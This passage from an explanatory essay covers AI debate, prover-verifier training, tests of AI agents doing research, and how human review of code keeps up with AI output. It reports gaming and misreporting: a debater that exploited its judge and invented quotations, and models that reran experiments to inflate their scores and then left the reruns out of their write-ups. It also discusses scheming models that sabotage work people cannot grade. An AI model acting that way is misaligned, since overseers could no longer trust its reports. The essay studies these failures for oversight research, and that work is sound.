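Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince a program of a handwritten digit's identity by showing it a few of the digit's pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that inspecting very little of a debate's transcript can be enough for a judge, even on complex questions.

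### A debate about bus passengers

Suppose an AI system writes a report for a city that claims its buses carried more passengers in 2025 than in 2024. Checking this would require the passenger counts for 731 days. A debate could go like this:

1. Alice defends the claim. She gives totals of 6,210,000 passengers for 2025 and 6,050,000 for 2024, and lists the monthly figures.
2. Bob accepts every figure except the one for March 2025. Alice says 720,000, and he says 527,400.
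3. Alice lists the 31 daily figures for March.
4. Bob accepts 30 of them and disputes 14 March. Alice says 214,000, and he says 21,400.
5. The judge opens the ticket records for 14 March and finds 21,400.

Somebody had typed an extra digit. Correcting it takes 192,600 passengers off the 2025 total, which leaves 6,017,400. That is fewer than in 2024, so the claim is false. The judge had to look up only one number. If Bob had disputed a correct figure, the same records would have shown that he was wrong.

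*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about a large change to a program. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to which version of a library the company has installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

The bus debate works because everyone agrees that the yearly total is the sum of the daily totals, and because the judge can look up the answer to the last question. Bob also had to be able to find the wrong day, which isn't always possible.

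### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates, mostly on physics questions, in which people played all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a false step that neither side could locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks a number X, and makes two claims: the number has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X (apart from itself). The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

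Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, but in their physics debates the bad arguments were much harder to tell from good ones. In a million-step argument with one false step, a judge who checks a random step will almost certainly find that step correct, as they would in a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or if its conclusion would hold despite a few errors.

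They also think that experts are justified in being 90% sure of many answers even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on intuition from long experience. An editor's sense that a chapter drags is a plausible example, leaving aside whether there is a right answer.

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the error:

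1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice chooses a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that sub-claim.

If neither can find an error, Bob wins. In the RSA-2048 example, he could give each of the two claims a 50% probability, and Alice couldn't show that either figure was wrong without knowing where a factor lies.

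This protection has a drawback, because Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is fragile. Suppose her conclusion needs 100 independent sub-claims to be true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance. The chance that they are all true is about 37%. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if she can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined this stability condition incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

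In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler method for the same class of problems. In their example, the debaters agree that an assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the assumption is unjustified, no more than half of the papers support it, so at least a quarter of those on her list don't. Bob can check ten papers from the list at random, and about 94% of the time he will find at least one that doesn't support the assumption. If Alice had listed only 50 papers out of 99, one mistake would change the result, so Bob could win by objecting that her argument was too sensitive.

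Their proofs assume that everyone has agreed on how the parts determine the whole, in this case by a majority of papers. They also treat human judgement as an oracle that gives a fixed answer to any question.

### A debate about a moving story

Neither assumption is safe for a story. Suppose an AI system has written one about a widow who puts out two cups at breakfast on the first page and only one on the last. Alice claims that the story is moving, and Bob denies it:

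1. Alice makes three sub-claims. The opening shows grief without naming it, the dialogue is restrained, and the ending makes the reader feel the loss again.
2. Bob accepts the first two but disputes the ending, which he calls sentimental.
3. Alice divides her claim about the ending. The cups return, the widow now puts out only one, and this change makes the reader feel the loss.
4. Bob accepts that the cups return and that she puts out only one. He denies that this makes the reader feel the loss.
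5. The judge rereads the last paragraph.

In the bus debate, the judge could open the ticket records at this point. Here the judge can only respond to the paragraph, and another judge may respond differently. Alice could go on to discuss the rhythm of the last sentence or the choice of "cup" over "mug". Bob can accept these descriptions and still deny that they make the ending moving, so the final step is as much a matter of taste as the original claim.

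The debaters could agree to ask 100 readers whether the ending moved them and accept the majority's answer. That would settle a factual claim about those readers, but the debaters could have skipped the debate and asked the same readers about the whole story.

Even if the judge accepted everything Alice said about the parts, there would be no agreed rule for combining those judgments into a verdict on the story. Sibley argued that a feature can help one work and harm another. Restrained dialogue, for example, may strengthen one story and make another cold. The ending might be moving by itself but too neat after that opening. A majority vote across the parts would miss this, and a judge who weighs them by feel still has to judge the story as a whole.

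The stability requirement could also rule out good judgements about creative works. In factual debates, it is sensible to distrust an argument that one small change would overturn. But if Sibley is right that a slight change can decide whether a work is delicate, the best case for a story may depend on a single word.

A debate can still show judges things they have missed. Bob might point out that slanting light falls across the kitchen in four scenes, or that the widow reads a letter on page 9 that she burned on page 3. The judge can confirm both in a minute. The letter is almost certainly a mistake. The light could be a cliché or a deliberate refrain, and the judge can reread the scenes to decide.

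Pointing things out also influences how people read. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can steer the judge through its choice and framing of evidence, even when every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct. This is harder to guard against with a story, because there is no correct verdict to check the judge's against. If Bob warns a reader about sentimentality, the reader may find it in an ending that would otherwise have moved them.

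### Experiments with a right answer

Most experiments on debate use questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge doesn't. In early studies, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, so some of the benefit may have come from finding evidence rather than from exposing bad arguments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people as judges, without giving the debaters hidden texts. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI consultant,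 which argued for one answer whether or not it was right.

| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and voted in groups, with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved the judges' answers, but from a low starting point. The percentages for people who judged alone correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, and 53 isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

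*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate made people more accurate than a single adviser did, this time on disputed claims about COVID-19 and even when people had strong opinions beforehand. AI judges instructed to adopt a human persona were more accurate than the human judges. The two studies give fairly consistent support for debate with human judges, but their results differ on whether AI judges can replace human judges.

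These experiments used debate to answer questions. Kenton and colleagues used it in training, with the weak judge that had accepted impersonations of itself. They trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge reads both and votes eight times, and each player's score is their share of the votes. If Alice gets six votes, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25.

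| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| The weak judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while approval rose |
| The weak judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| A program with the correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The last column matters more than the small gain of two percentage points. Without the answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to leave running.

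Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

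They chose mathematics so that they could measure this. They warn that on subjective tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning. Elasky and colleagues likewise leave open whether their results apply to creative writing. Bowkis and colleagues consider it unclear whether debate, amplification or similar methods work at all for research tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

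### Experiments without a right answer

If no answer counts as correct, researchers can't measure whether debate makes judges more accurate, but they can still measure what changes a judge's mind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first recorded which side each of four models took when asked directly. The models then debated in pairs, on both sides of each question, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

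When the debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. The judge's prior view probably explains much of this, though one side of a dilemma may also be easier to defend. When the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second. Researchers could show that speaking order had an influence it shouldn't have, but without a known answer to compare against, as a factual question would have, they couldn't tell which verdicts were mistakes.

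The models won more often when they argued for the side they had originally taken. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments from the same model, it rated the ones against the model's original view as clearer and more relevant. The two measures therefore conflicted on whether models argue better for their original view, and without a right answer the researchers had no independent way to choose between them.

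Training a writing model with debate would have the same problem, because a model that won more debates about its stories might only have learned what the judge already liked. The developer would need to show the stories to readers who had not seen the debates.

### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write work that a weaker judge can follow. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a prover-verifier game on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates highly, which must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions and becomes harder to fool, and the game repeats. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions become clearer, because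 the verifier has learned to give lower ratings to solutions with gaps or shortcuts that could hide errors.

Training a prover to be clear can make it less accurate, since it has to learn to solve problems and explain itself at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives these jobs to separate models. A solver that has already been trained produces the solution, and a translator learns to rewrite it in a form the verifier can check. In the experiments, the solutions became easier to follow without making the system less accurate, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

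The verifier can learn only because somebody knows which solutions are correct. A developer could try the same game with fiction, using readers' preferences in place of correct answers. Filling in a missing step improves a proof, but a weak judge may also reward a story for spelling things out, which can make it worse. For example, the easiest way to make a weak judge recognise that the story about the widow is sad would be to add a sentence saying that she misses her husband. The expert readers who compared human and AI prose marked passages down for explaining too much, and many of them would probably cut that sentence.

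## Automated research and the limits of human review

A program can check some claims in a machine-learning paper, for example by rerunning the code to confirm that a new training method scored two points higher than the old one. But a reader has to judge whether the comparison was fair, whether two points matter, and whether the authors asked a good question. AI companies hope to automate all of this work, and in 2026 several groups tested how much of it AI agents could do without help.

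### Two papers in six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

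They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect data shift, which occurs when new data differ from what it expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The authors rejected both results.

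| Criterion | Personas | Data shift | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 | Unprincipled choice of data and experiments; conclusions that didn't follow |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Dense writing that hid what mattered |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Limited interest; weak case for improving on earlier work |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Some new data and methods, but mostly built on earlier work |
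| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 | Clear rejections |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a software bug and a deadline extension. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

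The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the data-shift project, the agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

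The agents even failed some requirements that a program could have checked. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Each agent could also ask AI reviewers for comments. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, including the one about the leap. But it listed them among many minor points, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would make such reviews useful for training. They can't confirm this, because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

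Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team took reasonable precautions, such as publishing the reviews and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, where most of the same failures appeared. But they could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

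### Matching a human discovery

A scored evaluation depends less on the graders' opinions. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique and compared the results with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models had seen the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

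On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. But it also slowed training, and when the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had copied. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than these. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose a useless method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 61.5 on average, and a reader who sees only that figure will think the method works. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them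 out.

So even with a score, someone had to judge which improvements counted. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the models' research carefully, which makes the research less useful. Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their agents, which gave up attractive claims and reported negative results. The score gave Epoch AI's agents something to inflate, but it may not explain the contrast, because the models and tasks also differed.

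Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but none matched the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it.

Agents do better when a score captures the whole task. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts, for example at making a small language model train faster. The company Prime Intellect gave 18 models a task of this kind, in 153 runs of up to eight days. It says it is not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would work in real training. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that once beat the solution from a paper honoured at a leading conference, but couldn't do so reliably.

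AI can contribute a lot to research despite these failures. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, reads it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as evidence that progress in capabilities has at least doubled in speed, largely because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. A company can gain a great deal from agents that run experiments and improve scores while its staff choose the questions. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster AI progress may not require the open-ended skills they tested.

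### Two committees, the same papers

Few papers get graders who have spent months on the same question. Conference reviewers may have only a few hours, and NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's main arguments without checking every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference tested how reliable its reviewing was by sending the same papers to two committees. Jan Leike found the 77% agreement between committees encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues are more pessimistic about these results, because about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing.

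Both descriptions can be true. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree about 250, then 125 papers are accepted only by the first committee and 125 only by the second. Each committee therefore rejects half of what the other accepts. Both accept another 125 papers, twice as many as they would if they chose at random. The reviewers are recognising something, but whether a good paper is accepted still depends partly on luck.

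On these round numbers, the committees' kappa is about 0.33, somewhat below the 0.41 that the creative writers reached when comparing human prose with prose from models given only instructions. The comparison is rough, since the writers chose between two passages while the committees decided which papers to accept. Still, it gives little reason to think that scientists agree much more about what is worth publishing than writers do about prose.

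A company can cite an accepted paper as proof that its AI can do research without disclosing how many papers it submitted. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues mention a better-documented case from 2025, in which the company Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

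### Measuring research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth the time. Testing a model's taste requires using somebody's taste as the standard. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on 77% of the final pairs of proposals, after discussing them and dropping close calls. Even a model that judged like a typical member of that group would therefore match another member only about three times in four.

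Marking work against a rubric can reveal progress that repeated rejections would hide. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and applied the standards they expect of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That doesn't make a plan 65% as useful as a good one, because a plan that lost its points for failing to notice that somebody had already answered the question would be worthless.

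AI reviewers are cheaper than human ones, but they disagree with each other. In the shadow evaluations, a free tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the other reviewers criticised heavily, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own. A developer who used it as a reward would risk training a model to write papers that score well with one lenient reviewer.

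### Automating alignment research

If reviewers accept a weak paper on personas, other researchers may waste some time on it. The stakes are higher in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, because a mistaken verdict could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate it:

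- "Number go up" research has a precise measure, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet.
- Normal science requires judgement about which experiments are interesting and what they mean, but further experiments or mathematics can correct that judgement.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, leaves people with little to do but think and argue about it.

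The categories depend on the tests available, not on the talent required. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

He classifies much of alignment research as normal science. For example, researchers found that models trained on insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways, a result that others can repeat and probe. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying threats that nobody can test yet, or combining many experiments into an argument that a system is safe.

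AI could produce conceptual work that convinces reviewers but is wrong. This could happen without intent, because a model trained on reviewers' approval may learn to appeal to their biases, which Carlsmith calls sycophancy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even well-meaning research agents could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". Testing a powerful system directly would be too dangerous, so researchers have to measure substitutes such as honesty.

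The data-shift paper suggests what such a mistake might look like. Suppose an agent tests an AI system for hidden goals in six ways, finds nothing, and concludes that the system has none. Viet Nguyen objected to this same leap. A reviewer in a hurry might let it pass if it came with hundreds of well-run experiments.

Carlsmith still thinks people have "a real shot" at automating this work safely. He says the AI needs only to match the best human researchers, whose work other people already evaluate. But he admits that people disagree about which alignment research is good. People also usually have reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and they may not have reason to believe the same about an AI.

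He therefore recommends studying how the AI behaves as well as what it writes. If developers can grade physics problems at the two easiest levels but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that it can also be trusted on the third. This test fails if the model is scheming, since it could behave well on the problems people can grade and sabotage the others.

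His most promising suggestion is to automate the empirical research first and use it to improve the evaluation of the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI debate or some other aid helps those people. This would produce evidence about work that otherwise offers very little. But researchers can only plant mistakes that somebody already recognizes, so they couldn't plant an error that every expert shares, like the nineteenth-century belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about these shared errors.

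Carlsmith also takes some comfort from economics, since companies in many fields need to evaluate vague, open-ended work and so have good reason to solve the problem. A commenter on the essay replies that commercial progress eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Another critic, whose argument Carlsmith restates, points out that training can't penalise the failure people care about most, an AI takeover. Carlsmith concedes part of this in the essay, acknowledging that a company can retry a failed training run but may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed safety argument.

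### Reviewing twice as much code

Reviewers can also fail because they have too much to read. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who helped look for bugs in Lean's kernel, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

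*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging) per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but human review did not keep up.

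| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

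AI probably didn't cause the whole increase in output. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other companies may gain less.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This suggests that AI did not fill the product with changes that broke it immediately, because developers would then have had to undo many more of them. Developers also made no more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

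But developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the change. Reversions therefore don't include faulty changes that developers repair with another change, or security holes that nobody has found. Code that works but is hard to maintain, like many of the patches that METR's reviewers wouldn't have merged, may never be reverted.

The reversion rate also depends on how closely developers check the changes. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of them, so the reversion rate is 2%. If 6% are faulty but busier developers notice and revert only a third, the rate is still 2%. The researchers have no evidence that this happened, but they say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems, so they can't rule out a loss of quality.

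The number of reversions can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. At the rates of AI use in April 2026, they estimate that each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversions. There were more faulty changes to clean up, even though the share fell.

### Spending scarce attention

One way to cope is to examine a small sample thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of a laboratory's research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. The staff would need to understand the design and what the code does in depth, but would not need to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they understood it.

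Random sampling is good at revealing common problems but often misses rare ones. If nobody understands 5% of a company's projects, 50 randomly chosen audits have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If an agent has sabotaged one project in a thousand, 50 audits have only a 5% chance of including one. Choosing the most important projects to audit improves the odds of catching a mistake where it would do the most harm. The prospect of an audit may also make staff more careful, though Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the scheme at a laboratory. Even researchers who understand a project perfectly may share its mistaken assumptions.

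Another option is to have AI review everything first. If 10 of 100 papers are good, and an AI reviewer passes nine of those and 18 of the others, people have to read only 27 papers but lose one good one. This saves time only if the AI reviewer reduces the amount of work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that after software projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and about 14% more comments on each one. Contributors had also begun to submit more changes. The AI reviews in the shadow evaluations had a related weakness, as they found the serious faults but didn't separate them from the trivial ones.

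Reviewers can also refuse work until its author makes more of it checkable. They could require an agent to submit its code, its data and an automatic log of every experiment, including failed ones. A program could then confirm the reported figures and count the runs, which would have exposed the reruns that Owen and Bye discovered. If an argument depends on a mathematical lemma, the agent could supply a Lean proof, and a person would need to read only the formal statement.

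This saves more attention than sampling, because a program can apply it to every submission. But it can't make up for bad study design. The agents in the shadow evaluations supplied a script that reproduced all their results, but the data were too narrow to support the conclusions.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes to accept without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A laboratory could do the same for research by having programs check the figures while experts review the choice of data and the conclusions drawn from the results. Experts would still have to know the subject well enough to recognise a leap like the one in the data-shift paper, and they may lose that knowledge if agents do all the research.
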